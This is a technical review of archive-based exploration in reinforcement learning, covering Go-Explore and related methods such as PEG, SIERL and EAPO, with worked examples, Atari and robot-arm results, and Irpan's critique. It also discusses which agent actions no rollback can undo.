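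Hu and colleagues compared PEG with four other exploration methods, over ten runs in each of four simulated environments. MEGA, the method closest to Go-Explore, chooses goals from the least-visited regions the agent has already reached. MEGA and PEG used the same world-model method and exploring policy, so comparing them isolates the effect of how goals are chosen. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks with a robot arm, PEG succeeded about 30 per cent of the time and every other method stayed near zero. In a maze for a four-legged robot, PEG had visited states in the farthest part about 68,000 times by the middle of training, compared with about 3,000 for MEGA.

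In the robot maze, PEG did worse when it could choose only among states it had already visited, as it would with an archive. In a walking task, an agent that explored from the start of each episode sometimes did better than MEGA, so returning to a poorly chosen state can be worse than not returning at all.

PEG depends on its world model, and Hu and colleagues think it will probably struggle with long tasks because the model has to predict many steps ahead. They also doubt that exploration without any information about the task can succeed in reasonable time when the space of possible goals is very large.

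### Ranking the frontier by cost

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* presents SIERL, a method for tasks with a known goal. At the start of an episode, the agent heads for a sub-goal on the frontier of what it has explored, then tries to reach the main goal from there. Each sub-goal is a state paired with an action to try in it.

SIERL first removes pairs that the agent already knows too well. It computes the familiarity of a state visited N times as N/(N + 1) and multiplies these values along the path. A path of ten states visited 99 times each has a familiarity of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. If the agent has visited each state only 9 times, the familiarity is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The cut-off was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the environment. SIERL also removes the pairs with the fewest visits because they may be flukes.

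It gives each remaining pair a score that combines three costs:

novelty cost^(w_n) · (w_c · cost-to-come + w_g · cost-to-go).

The cost-to-come is the estimated cost of getting from the start to the sub-goal, and the cost-to-go is the estimated cost of getting from there to the main goal. The novelty cost is higher for pairs with fewer visits. SIERL is most likely to pick the pair with the lowest score, so within the frontier it favours places the agent has practised reaching, whereas a count-based rule would favour less-visited ones.

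The paper tested SIERL in small grid worlds, with ten runs per method. In three hallways where the agent has to repeat an exact sequence of moves, SIERL reached the main goal about as reliably as an agent with an exploration bonus. In a world of four connected rooms, the agent with the bonus did better. But in the four-room world and in one with a large concave obstacle, SIERL reached randomly chosen goals more often than any of the four methods it was compared with. It also did best in a hallway where each move had a 20 per cent chance of going sideways. The comparison did not include plain Go-Explore.

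It is less clear that SIERL's results depend on this particular ranking. Picking sub-goals at random from the frontier made SIERL notably worse at reaching the main goal in the four-room world, so some ranking helps. But changing the three weights in one of the hallways had almost no effect. In a harder world with nine rooms and locked doors, settings that imitate MEGA by favouring novelty, ignoring both travel costs and dropping the familiarity cut-off performed almost as well as the original. The cost-to-go is also inherently difficult to estimate, because the agent may never have reached the goal whose distance it has to estimate.

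### Letting a language model choose

Intelligent Go-Explore, by Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), replaces the formulas with the judgement of a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model). According to *TopoExplore*, the model reads the archive and chooses which state to return to, which actions to try from there, and which new states are interesting enough to store.

A language model can supply knowledge that designers otherwise have to write into the selection weights. The key bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, for example, exists because a person knew that keys open doors. A language model given a description of the state has probably learned this from its training text, and it may also identify useful objects that no designer thought of.

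Intelligent Go-Explore is slow because every decision requires a call to the model. If a call takes one second and each step needs two calls, one to choose the action and one to judge the result, then a million steps take 23 days. Plain Go-Explore ran a million steps in the grid worlds above in about four minutes. Intelligent Go-Explore is therefore practical only if the model's good judgement greatly reduces the number of steps needed. *TopoExplore* cites this drawback but does not include the method in its experiments, so it does not show whether using a model's judgement finds closed rooms faster than using the geometry.

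Using the model to choose which states to store adds a risk that the other rules in this section don't have. If the model classifies a state as uninteresting and leaves it out, the program can't return to that state until the agent happens to reach it again. A bad choice of where to return wastes only one attempt, because the program can choose differently next time.

### The rules on one small archive

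The rules are easiest to compare on the same cells. Suppose an agent is exploring a building to reach a known goal, and the program has to choose between four stored cells on the same level:

| Cell | Times seen | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | In a cupboard with no other exit |
| B | 99 | Holding a key, at the foot of a hard climb to a locked door |
| C | 24 | In a corridor just below an unvisited 3-by-3 patch that the agent has walked round |
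| D | 35 | On a landing that is easy to reach and close to the goal |

For the Montezuma's Revenge weights, suppose that A has no horizontal neighbours in the archive, B has one, and C and D have two each. Only B gets the key bonus, because the archive also holds a state with the key at each of the other three places. For TopoExplore, the four cells belong to an archive of 100, whose other cells complete the ring around the patch.

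| Rule | Likeliest choice | Reason | Where the rule assumes value lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | A | Its weight is 0.5; the others have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.17 | Near rarely seen states |
| Counts with neighbours and keys | B | Its weight is 1.2; A has 0.7 | At gaps in the map, and wherever the agent holds more keys |
| TopoExplore | C | Its share of the hole bonus is about 77; ordinary scores are far lower | Inside places the agent has surrounded but not entered |
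| PEG | B | It has the highest expected exploration value | Where the agent can get to and its world models disagree |
| SIERL | D | It has the lowest costs, and B is too familiar to qualify | On practised routes that lead towards the goal |
| Intelligent Go-Explore | Probably B | A key and a locked door suggest a next step | Where general knowledge suggests progress |

PEG's choice depends on how reliably the policy reaches each cell. Suppose exploring from B is worth 10, exploring from C is worth 4, and the other two cells are worth less. The policy always reaches C, but when it misses B it ends up somewhere worthless. If it reaches B half the time, B has an expected value of 5 and PEG chooses B. If it reaches B only one time in five, that value falls to 2 and PEG chooses C.

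Any of these choices can be wrong. The patch beside C may be solid, the door above B may lead to a dead end, and the landing at D may be close to the goal only in a straight line. The rules differ in how they recover from such a mistake. Visit counts, the Montezuma's Revenge weights and TopoExplore give every cell some minimum chance of selection, and *TopoExplore* proves that on a finite grid this is enough for the agent to reach every cell eventually. SIERL's familiarity filter has no such minimum. If the only way forward is the hard climb from B, SIERL will not pick B as a sub-goal while its path counts as too familiar, so the agent can make the climb only if it passes through B on the way elsewhere.

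## Getting back to a stored state

Choosing a cell helps only if the agent can get back to it. The program can restore a saved copy of the simulator, replay the recorded actions from the start, or run a policy that has learned to reach stored cells. These options differ in how many steps they take and whether they work when the environment is random. They also determine whether the search produces a policy that can act on its own or only a list of actions that worked once.

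### Restoring, replaying or acting

Restoring is the fastest option because the program loads the saved state and the agent doesn't have to take any steps to reach it. When Ecoffet and colleagues restored states, the agent then took 100 random actions in the Atari games, or 30 with the robot arm. It repeated its previous action 95 per cent of the time in the games and 90 per cent with the arm, which kept it moving in one direction for a while. Restoring requires a simulator that the program can save and reload, so it doesn't work for a physical robot or a live website.

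Replaying requires only the list of actions and a way to restart the environment. It takes as many steps as the stored path, and it is reliable only if the same actions always have the same effects. Atari games meet this condition unless the tester adds sticky actions, a setting that replaces the agent's chosen action with the previous one 25 per cent of the time. If a path switches from one action to another 20 times and every switch has to happen on time, a replay succeeds with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent.

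A goal-conditioned policy reacts to the agent's actual state, so it can correct for a late jump or an obstacle that has moved. But the agent still has to travel all the way to the stored state, and the policy needs training before it can reach distant states.

To compare how many steps each way of returning takes, suppose the stored path is 1,000 steps long and the agent explores for 100 steps after it arrives. Suppose also that the policy reaches the cell half the time, and that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

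| Way to return | What it needs | Steps per exploration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved state | A simulator that can save and reload | 100 | The search produces no policy |
| Replay the actions | An environment without randomness | 1,100 | One deviation can ruin the attempt |
| Run a policy | Training | 2,100 | The policy may fail to arrive |

Replaying actions and running a policy also require something to return the agent to the start between attempts. This is trivial in a simulator, but a physical robot may need a person to carry it back. Restoring a saved state keeps the results of any lucky random events that led to it, so a path found this way may not work a second time.

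### Leading a policy along the stored path

Policy-based Go-Explore, the version that Ecoffet and colleagues built for environments without saved states, trains its policy while it explores. In early tests, they gave the policy the chosen cell as its goal and let it find its own way. This worked badly, probably because such policies tend to fail when the goal is far away. They therefore led the policy along the cells of the stored path:

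1. The program lists the cells on the path to the chosen cell and merges consecutive repeats, so time spent standing still doesn't count.
2. It gives the policy the next cell on the list as a subgoal.
3. The agent meets the subgoal if it reaches that cell or any of the nine after it. If the subgoal is cell 5, for example, any cell from 5 to 14 will do.
4. The agent earns a reward of 1, and the subgoal moves to the cell after the one it reached.
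5. At the last cell, the agent earns 3 and starts to explore.

The agent also receives the game's own reward, limited to between −2 and 2 at each step.

The window of ten cells lets an agent skip cells, but the agent gets no reward for those it skips. On a path of 21 cells, an agent that visits each one in turn earns 20 × 1 + 3 = 23. An agent that jumps ahead as far as the window allows reaches cells 10, 20 and 21 and earns only 5. It gets its rewards sooner, which is some advantage because the training discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per step. The window's main benefit is that an agent that misses one cell by accident doesn't have to turn back for it.

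A new path is hard to learn from because the agent may have got past an obstacle only once, through a series of random actions, so the program adds self-imitation. Of its 256 parallel copies of the agent, 16 replay stored paths instead of acting, and the policy trains on these replays. It learns to copy a recorded action only if the reward collected from that point on was higher than the policy's current estimate of it. If the recorded reward was 12 and the estimate is 4, the difference of 8 determines how strongly training favours the action. If the estimate is 15, training does not favour the action.

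The policy can also get stuck by becoming nearly certain of an action that doesn't work. To prevent this, the program makes its choices more random the longer it fails to make progress. It divides the policy's raw scores for the actions, from which it computes their probabilities, by

e = 1 + (0.01 · max(0, t − T))²,

where t is the number of steps since the agent last met a subgoal, and T is the number of steps that the stored path took over the same stretch. Nothing changes until the agent is slower than the original path. For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent, the effect is as follows:

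| Steps overdue | Divisor (e) | Probability of the favoured action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 2 | 91% |
| 200 | 5 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 101 | 51% |

The program ends the episode once the agent is 1,000 steps overdue. Increasing randomness only when the agent has stalled addresses derailment more precisely than a constant share of random actions would, because the agent still acts with little randomness where it knows the way. Ecoffet and colleagues expect that this rule explains a substantial part of their method's advantage over DTSIL, a similar method that another team developed independently. However, they did not test the rule separately, and the two methods differ in several other ways.

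### Exploring with the policy

After the agent arrives, it can explore with random actions, as before, or let the policy pursue further goals. In the second case, the program has a 10 per cent chance of choosing a neighbouring cell that is not in the archive as the goal, a 22.5 per cent chance of choosing any neighbouring cell, and a 67.5 per cent chance of choosing a cell from the archive. The agent gets a new goal when it reaches the current one or after 100 steps without success.

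Ecoffet and colleagues compared exploring with the policy to exploring with random actions. Each time the program arrived at a stored state, it chose between the two at random with equal probability, so both methods started from similar situations equally often. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, exploring with the policy found about four times as many cells as random actions did. The two methods did equally well at the start of training, and the gap grew as the policy acquired skills. This fits their explanation that a policy has to learn to cross a type of obstacle only once, whereas a program taking random actions has to solve it afresh each time.

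The agent also found about twice as many new cells on the way to its goals as it did through random actions after arrival. Returning therefore contributes to exploration, although these total counts do not show which activity finds more cells per step.

Both games used hand-made cells that included the character's position, so the program could set an unvisited neighbouring cell as the agent's goal. It is less clear how the program would set such goals with cells made from shrunken frames, which have no obvious neighbours.

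### Turning a path into a reliable policy

When the program restores saved states, the search ends with a sequence of actions that worked once in a game without randomness. A second training stage, called robustification, uses such sequences to produce a policy that succeeds under randomness. Go-Explore does this with a modified version of the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen developed for learning from a single human demonstration.

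The algorithm works backwards through the demonstration. Suppose the demonstration picks up its last treasure at step 990. The algorithm first places the agent at about step 980, where it needs only a few correct actions to get the treasure. The agent must score at least as much as the demonstration did from that point on, but it doesn't have to copy the demonstration's actions. Once enough attempts succeed, the algorithm moves the start a little earlier, so the agent has only a short new stretch to learn before it reaches a part of the game it can already play. Training continues until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

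The original version moved the starting point back once 20 per cent of attempts matched the demonstration. Salimans and Chen also tried moving it on a fixed schedule, but found that adjusting it to the agent's progress was crucial on difficult tasks. Their agent for Montezuma's Revenge trained for two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and they lacked the resources to repeat the run to see how consistent the result was.

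That agent trained with very little randomness. When Salimans and Chen added sticky actions after training, its average score fell from 74,500 to 10,000. Replacing 1 per cent of its actions with random ones reduced the score to 8,400. Starting near the end of a demonstration solves the exploration problem, but the policy becomes robust only if training includes the randomness.

Ecoffet and colleagues accordingly used sticky actions throughout robustification. They made several other changes:

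- **More demonstrations.** Human demonstrations are expensive, but the search can produce new ones by running again. For each Atari game they used ten, from ten separate searches, and picked one at random for each episode. The agent can then settle on the best path and still learn from the others.
- **Ordinary starts.** An eleventh "demonstration" has no length, so the agent sometimes plays from the normal beginning. The program picks it less often the longer such games take. If they last 20 times as long as the other episodes, it picks the ordinary start once in 220 episodes.
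- **A lower threshold.** The start moves back once 10 per cent of attempts succeed.
- **Scaled rewards.** Many Atari agents train on rewards cut to −1 or 1, so a small penalty weighs as much as a large treasure. Because the search has already shown how large the rewards in a game are, the program can multiply them all by one suitable factor and keep their proportions.

The robot arm's ten demonstrations all came from one search and were chosen because they shared the fewest actions. In some, the arm gently placed the object on the shelf, and in others it threw the object. To make sure the object stayed there, the agent had to keep acting for up to 54 steps after success and lost a point if the object left the shelf. Of 200 training runs, 198 produced a reliable policy.

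Restoring saved states during exploration postpones much of the computation needed for returning until the robustification stage. In Montezuma's Revenge with hand-made cells, the two stages used 20 billion frames in total: 1 billion for each of ten searches and 10 billion for robustification. Policy-based Go-Explore used 12 billion and needed no second stage. In Pitfall, the two-stage method used 25 billion frames and the policy-based method used 10 billion. The two-stage method reached much higher scores in both games, so these totals don't show that training a policy from the start is a better use of frames.

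The backward algorithm also has to start the agent partway through a demonstration, so it needs a simulator that can be reset to that point. Restoring states during the search and then robustifying the result doesn't work in an environment that can't be reset this way, even if someone supplies a perfect path.

### What resets buy in theory

These results don't show whether resets make learning possible where it would otherwise fail, or only make it faster. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies this question for an agent with local simulator access, which means that during training it can reset, but only to states it has already visited. Its final policy must work without resets. Go-Explore has this kind of access when it restores saved states.

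According to their survey of earlier work, resets had been proven to help when the value of a state is a weighted sum of known features, but almost nothing was known about richer models such as neural networks. Their main theorem covers the richer models under two assumptions.

The first is that the learner's set of candidate value functions must include the correct one. Each function predicts how much reward the agent can still collect after any action in any state if it acts as well as possible from then on.

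The other assumption, coverability, concerns the environment. It requires that, for each time step, there is one fixed probability distribution over state-action pairs such that no policy visits any pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns to it. When C is small, no policy can take the agent far outside what this distribution covers. If the environment has only 100 underlying situations and 4 actions, C is at most 400, even if each situation can produce endless different images.

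Under these assumptions, an algorithm called SimGolf finds a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most

H⁵ · C² · log(N/δ) / ε⁴,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, N is the number of candidate functions, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

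Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the bound by 32, whereas each state added to the blind cliff walk doubled the number of random steps needed to find the reward. The bound is far too large to use as an estimate. With 100 steps, C = 400 and ε = 0.5, it exceeds 10¹⁶ samples. But it shows that the number of samples needed grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

SimGolf uses resets differently from Go-Explore. In each round it picks the most optimistic candidate that still fits the data and follows its recommendations for a full episode from the start. It then resets to each state it visited, repeats the action it took there many times, and averages the results. Suppose an action leads to a total reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A candidate that predicts 5 is correct on average, but it is wrong by 5 after every attempt. Without averaging, the learner can't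 easily distinguish a bad prediction from bad luck, and the error that chance adds differs between candidates.

The theorem therefore explains little of Go-Explore's success in Atari games without sticky actions. In those games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so averaging over repeated attempts adds nothing. Go-Explore benefits from skipping the steps needed to reach the frontier again, and SimGolf doesn't skip them.

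The theorem does not prove that resets are necessary, either. By analogy with known results about learning from fixed data, Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that the same two assumptions would not be enough without resets. SimGolf is also impractical, because finding the most optimistic candidate in a large set takes too much computation.

Resets do settle one previously open case, the exogenous block problem, in which a few hidden situations respond to the agent's actions while everything else in view changes on its own. A robot in a room with a television is an example. Such problems have a small C whatever is on the screen, so the number of samples SimGolf needs doesn't depend on how many images the television can show. This assumes that the learner's candidate decoders, which extract the hidden situation from what the agent sees, include a correct one. Earlier methods without resets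 needed further restrictions, for instance that the hidden situations change without randomness.

Their other algorithm, RVFS, requires less computing and resembles Go-Explore more closely. It keeps a small collection of state-action pairs, restarts from them, and tests whether its value estimates still hold in the states it reaches. If a test fails, it adds the pair where the failure occurred and refits its estimates. RVFS therefore stores states where its predictions failed, rather than states in new cells as Go-Explore does, and it can ignore a new state where its estimates already hold. Its guarantee needs stronger assumptions than SimGolf's. One version, for example, requires the best action in every state to be better than the others by a fixed margin.

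### Teaching language-model agents to go back

A language-model agent that operates a phone or a website usually can't reload the environment. If it opens the wrong menu, it has to find an action that closes the menu. *Learning to Explore* (Hua, Yue and Ren, 2026) argues that current agents lack this ability and that training therefore undervalues exploration. If the agent can't get back, an action that revealed something useful is also blamed for everything that goes wrong afterwards.

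Simply telling agents to explore did not help much. Hua and colleagues tried it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, with four existing training methods and three model sizes. Success rates fell in 8 of the 12 combinations.

Exploration-Aware Policy Optimization (EAPO) begins by teaching the agent rollback. A teacher model sees the current state and the one before it, and proposes an action that leads back, such as pressing a "back" button. EAPO keeps the example only if the action restores the earlier state, then trains the agent to produce the same action.

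In the reinforcement learning that follows, the agent writes down what it wants to find out and keeps a running summary of what it has seen. It earns a reward for completing the task, a smaller one for keeping to the required format, and an exploration reward equal to the larger of two estimates:

- the value of what it already knows for completing the task;
- γ² times the value of that knowledge plus the state it has just seen.

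The factor γ is at most 1, and it is squared because looking around takes two extra steps. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's current knowledge is worth 0.6, new information raises the reward only if it brings that value above 0.6/0.81 ≈ 0.74. This discourages the agent from exploring when it already knows enough.

EAPO also groups actions for comparison in training by state and by how many times the agent had already visited that state. Otherwise a first exploratory action would be compared with a final, well-informed one and appear worse. Without this grouping, exploration increased early in training and then collapsed, and so did performance.

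Hua and colleagues report these success rates for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | EAPO | Best other training method | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 76.0% | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 65.6% | 47.7% | 51.0% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 82.1% | 61.8% | 73.4% |
| OSWorld (desktop and web applications) | 64.3% | 55.6% | 62.9% |

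The gains over other training methods are large on all four benchmarks. The models in the last column date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to how EAPO compares with current models. Agents trained with EAPO took up to 10 more steps per task on average. The training overhead is less certain, since the paper puts it at about 30 per cent in one place and under 15 per cent in another.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from rollback. In their main ablations, Hua and colleagues removed the exploration reward, the grouping and the format reward one at a time, but not the rollback training. Rollback in EAPO is also more limited than a return in Go-Explore. The agent learns to undo its latest step and keeps a written summary, but has no archive of distant states to choose from.

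### Actions that no rollback undoes

Hua and colleagues want the agent to treat exploration as reversible. For opening a menu or scrolling down a page, this is reasonable, but some actions have effects outside the part of the world that the agent can restore:

- **A sent message.** The agent may be able to delete its own copy, and sometimes the recipient's, but not what the recipient has already read.
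- **A payment.** A refund is a new transaction that usually depends on the other party. It may take days, and it doesn't recover fees or undo what the recipient did with the money.
- **Published information.** Once someone has copied a password or a private document, taking down the page doesn't make it secret again.
- **A deletion without a backup.** The agent can create a new file with the same name but can't recover the contents.
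- **Physical damage.** The robot can go back to the kitchen door, but the vase stays broken.

The agent may not notice the difference. In tasks on a phone or computer, Hua and colleagues define the state as the visible screen plus the task. After a payment, the "back" button may return to exactly the same shopping page. If the check for a successful rollback compares only the screens, it will count the payment as undone. An archive cell that omits the broken vase has the same problem, but the payment example is inferred from the definition, and no one has reported such a failure.

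The training examples may add to the problem. The method discards every case in which the teacher failed to restore the earlier state, so the agent practises only on cases where going back worked. To avoid actions it can't undo, the agent would need to recognise them beforehand, and nothing in this stage teaches it to do so.

Restoring a simulator avoids all this as long as every effect stays inside the simulator. A test environment with its own mail server and simulated bank accounts can return completely to its earlier state. If it is connected to a real mail server, reloading it erases the agent's record of any message it sent, but doesn't unsend the message.

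## How much the archive helps: the evidence

The main evidence for archives comes from experiments that Go-Explore's creators published between 2018 and 2021. By 2020, a program without an archive had also passed the average human score in all of the Atari games described here. But the experiments still help to show how much of Go-Explore's success came from the archive itself, and how much came from reloadable simulators and hand-made cells.

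### Eleven hard Atari games

For the 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues picked eleven games that researchers considered hard to explore, or in which the best existing program scored below the average human. In most games, each final policy took ten searches of 2 billion frames each, then 10 billion frames of robustification, for a total of 30 billion frames. They trained five policies per game and averaged the scores.

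Every final test used sticky actions and began with a random number of do-nothing actions. During training, the program saved a copy of the network about every 14 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the most promising copies over 100 episodes each, then retested the best one over 1,000 new episodes. The retest matters because luck usually inflates the highest of many noisy scores. They compared the result with the best score that any of 23 earlier algorithms and variants had achieved with sticky actions.

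Two of the eleven games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, also served to test versions with hand-made cells:

| Player | Reloads saved states | Hand-made cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | No | No | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken frames | Yes | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-made cells | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
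| Go-Explore, trained return policy | No | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Each of the last two rows is an average of ten runs. The exact figure of 1,731,645 comes from the preprint, and the *Nature* version gives it as over 1.7 million.

Without game knowledge, Go-Explore scored almost four times the earlier record in Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero under these conditions, it beat the average human, though by only 8 per cent. It beat the average human in all eleven games and the earlier record in ten. In Freeway, it tied the earlier record at the maximum score of 34 points.

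Ecoffet and colleagues also ran the search alone on all 55 Atari games in a standard collection. It found paths that scored above the average human in every game, and above the best existing algorithm in 85.5 per cent of them. The second comparison favours Go-Explore, because its paths came from games without randomness, while the other algorithms were tested with sticky actions.

Results from the eleven games show that a path's score can be an unreliable guide to the final policy's score. In Gravitar, the average score fell from 13,385 for the search to 7,588 after robustification. In Montezuma's Revenge, it rose from 24,758 to 43,791. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute such increases to robustification, which tunes more finely for reward and can follow the best of ten paths.

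### What game knowledge and reloading contribute

Hand-made cells multiplied the score by about 40 in Montezuma's Revenge and by about 15 in Pitfall. The increase in Montezuma's Revenge is less impressive than it sounds, because all levels after the third are nearly identical and a policy that can finish level 3 can keep going. In the 2019 experiments by Ecoffet and colleagues, policies trained on paths that stopped at the end of level 3 went on to complete 50 levels on average.

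The score therefore depends heavily on how long the game lasts. The standard limit is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play. The 1.7 million points exceed the human record of 1.2 million, but most of them come from repeating essentially the same level.

Pitfall has a maximum score of 112,000, so a score of 102,571 means the agent collected nearly everything. The archive alone did not achieve this. In 2019, the search with hand-made cells had already visited all 255 rooms, but robustification failed on the full-length paths. Ecoffet and colleagues had to cut the paths from 18,000 actions to 9,000, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points. They suspected that the network could not distinguish places in Pitfall that look alike. The search did not have this problem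 because its cells recorded the room number, which the network was not given.

Neither game knowledge nor reloading seems to be enough without the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues cite another team's agent, which used a count-based bonus with the same hand-made features and scored only 12,240 in Montezuma's Revenge. UCT, a planning algorithm that searches a tree of possible moves, scored 0 in that game even when it could plan inside the emulator. These results come from separate studies with different settings, so they are evidence that the archive matters, but they don't measure exactly how much it contributes.

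The table also lacks a version that neither reloads states nor uses hand-made cells. Latent Go-Explore is such a version, and it found far fewer cells in Montezuma's Revenge than full Go-Explore did. The highest Atari scores came from agents with at least one of these aids, so they are weak evidence of how an agent with neither would perform.

### The robot arm

The robot experiment used a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the chosen shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues ran 50 searches per shelf, each of 20 million frames. Every search soon found a successful path and kept running to find shorter ones.

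Of the 200 robustification runs, 99 per cent succeeded, meaning that the arm kept its success rate above 98.5 per cent for about 20 million frames. An arm trained in a successful run could still fail occasionally.

Two control experiments show how hard the task was. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found no reward in 1 billion frames, in five runs per shelf. Ecoffet and colleagues then added a count-based bonus that used the same cells as Go-Explore. This version also found no reward in ten runs per shelf. Each run lasted 2 billion frames, 100 times the length of a Go-Explore search.

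They examined 20 of the bonus-driven runs for signs of derailment. They divided the start of the task into touching the object with one finger of the gripper, grasping it with both, and lifting it:

- All 20 runs discovered touching and grasping.
- In 18 runs, the count for grasping was less than or equal to a tenth of the count for touching.
- In one of the other two runs, the arm never lifted the object.
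- In the last run, it did lift the object, but the count for lifting was less than a tenth of the count for grasping.

The bonus for a cell visited n times was 1/√n. If each stage were a single cell, a tenfold gap in the counts would make the bonus for grasping √10, or about 3.2, times the bonus for touching. The agent therefore had a reason to grasp the object again and had already discovered how, yet it seldom did so. The derailment hypothesis would explain this, but so would grasping being hard for PPO to learn, whatever the agent's exploratory actions. Switching off those actions on the way to the grasp would help to separate the two explanations.

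The comparison is also limited because Go-Explore could reload a state in which the arm was already holding the object, whereas the bonus-driven agent had to grasp it again in every episode. The experiment shows that an archive with reloading beats a bonus without reloading, but not how much of the advantage comes from the archive. A version with a trained return policy would have made the comparison fairer, but Ecoffet and colleagues tested that version only in the two Atari games.

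### What counts as efficient

Go-Explore simulated 30 billion frames per policy. By that measure, it was in line with other large Atari experiments of its time. Ape-X used 22 billion frames and Never Give Up used 35 billion, and both algorithms also spread their training over many machines.

An agent that can't reload saved states could need far more actions in the environment. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues found that reloading reduced the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten compared with replaying every path from the start. If the same ratio held in 2021, the 20 billion search frames behind one policy would become at least 200 billion without reloading. They argue that reloading would save these frames in almost any practical use, since modern simulators can usually save and restore their states. This is reasonable for training in simulation, but it doesn't help an agent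 that has to learn on a physical machine or a live website.

The robot arm acts 12.5 times per second, with one action per frame, so 20 million frames correspond to about 18.5 days of continuous movement. That excludes the time a real arm would need to return to each stored state. Robustification took up to 2 billion frames in the successful runs, or about five years of movement.

Finding a solution often takes less total computation than learning to carry it out. In the 2019 experiments without game knowledge, the searches that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge took an average of 10.8 hours on a single machine with 22 processor cores. Robustification, the learning stage, took 2.4 days. In the 2021 experiments, each search ran on one machine, while robustification used eight, each with a graphics processor.

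Frame counts understate this difference. A search that takes random actions doesn't have to run or train a neural network, although about a quarter of its computation went into choosing the settings for the cells. Robustification has to run and train a network for every policy. It also benefits from having several paths, and in the Atari games each path normally requires its own search. In the 2019 attempts on Montezuma's Revenge, robustification succeeded 40 per cent of the time with a single path and in all five attempts with ten paths.

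### Irpan's objections

The November 2018 announcement of Go-Explore claimed more than 2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge with game knowledge and 35,000 without it. Alex Irpan critiqued it on his blog the same day. He liked the idea of returning to stored states, but doubted that the results justified saying Go-Explore had solved the game.

Irpan's most easily fixed objection was that the test conditions differed. The best earlier algorithm was tested with sticky actions, while Go-Explore was tested with only a random number of do-nothing actions at the start, after which the game was fully predictable. Irpan suggested adding sticky actions to robustification and reporting the new scores. Ecoffet and colleagues did so in 2019, and the score without game knowledge was 43,763, higher than the one they had announced, which settles the objection. Irpan also noted that the headline figure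 relied on game knowledge, though he considered this a minor matter of presentation. The later papers report results with and without game knowledge separately.

Irpan cared more about the training conditions. Go-Explore had searched in a game without randomness, and both the search and robustification relied on starting from chosen states. He cited research on simulated robots in which a wider range of starting states improved results more than almost any change of algorithm. He also recalled a program that scored 1 million points in Ms. Pac-Man by recording its path through each level and replaying it on later visits. It scored about 25,000 without this trick.

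Ecoffet and colleagues replied that there are two kinds of problem. In one, an agent must handle randomness only after training, as when a robot learns in a simulator before it enters the real world. In the other, it must also handle randomness while it learns. They limited their claims to the first kind and proposed separate benchmarks for the two. This clarifies their claim but does not show that the method works for the second kind.

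The version with a trained return policy is a stronger reply because it was trained with sticky actions throughout and could not reload states, the conditions Irpan had said would make a result worth attention. Its scores of 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall show that archives can work without reloading. But it still relied on hand-made cells, so these scores don't show that the method works without game knowledge.

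The version with a return policy also scored much lower than the version that reloads states, by a factor of about 18 in Montezuma's Revenge and 5 in Pitfall. Reloading may not account for the whole difference, because the version with a return policy was trained on fewer frames and its scores were still rising when training stopped. In Montezuma's Revenge, its episodes also ended at the first death.

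Two of Irpan's objections remain open. First, he doubted that solutions found in a predictable simulator would transfer to real robots or improve on standard control methods. The robot arm experiment was simulated, so it doesn't test either point. Second, he warned that a path found without randomness may rely on luck that no policy can reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues conceded in 2019 that this could make robustification impossible.

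### Agent57 and DTSIL

Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, mastered the hard Atari games without an archive of states to return to. It beat the average human in all 57 games of a standard set. It combines two exploration bonuses, one for novelty within an episode and one for novelty over all of training. It also learns several ways of weighing the combined bonus against the game's own reward, and which of them leads to the highest score.

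Ecoffet and colleagues compared its published scores with those of Go-Explore without game knowledge:

| Game | Go-Explore | Agent57 | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 197,376 | 61,508 | 1,383 | 2,630 |
| Bowling | 260 | 251 | 69 | 160 |
| Centipede | 1,422,628 | 412,848 | 10,166 | 12,017 |
| Freeway | 34 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 19,214 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
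| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 9,352 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 18,756 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 79,717 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −4,203 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 44,200 | 3,282 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 2,628 | 1,916 | 1,187 |

Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 in seven of the eleven games, though its leads in Bowling and Freeway were tiny. It scored nearly five times as much in Montezuma's Revenge, but Agent57 scored 2.7 times as much as Go-Explore in Pitfall.

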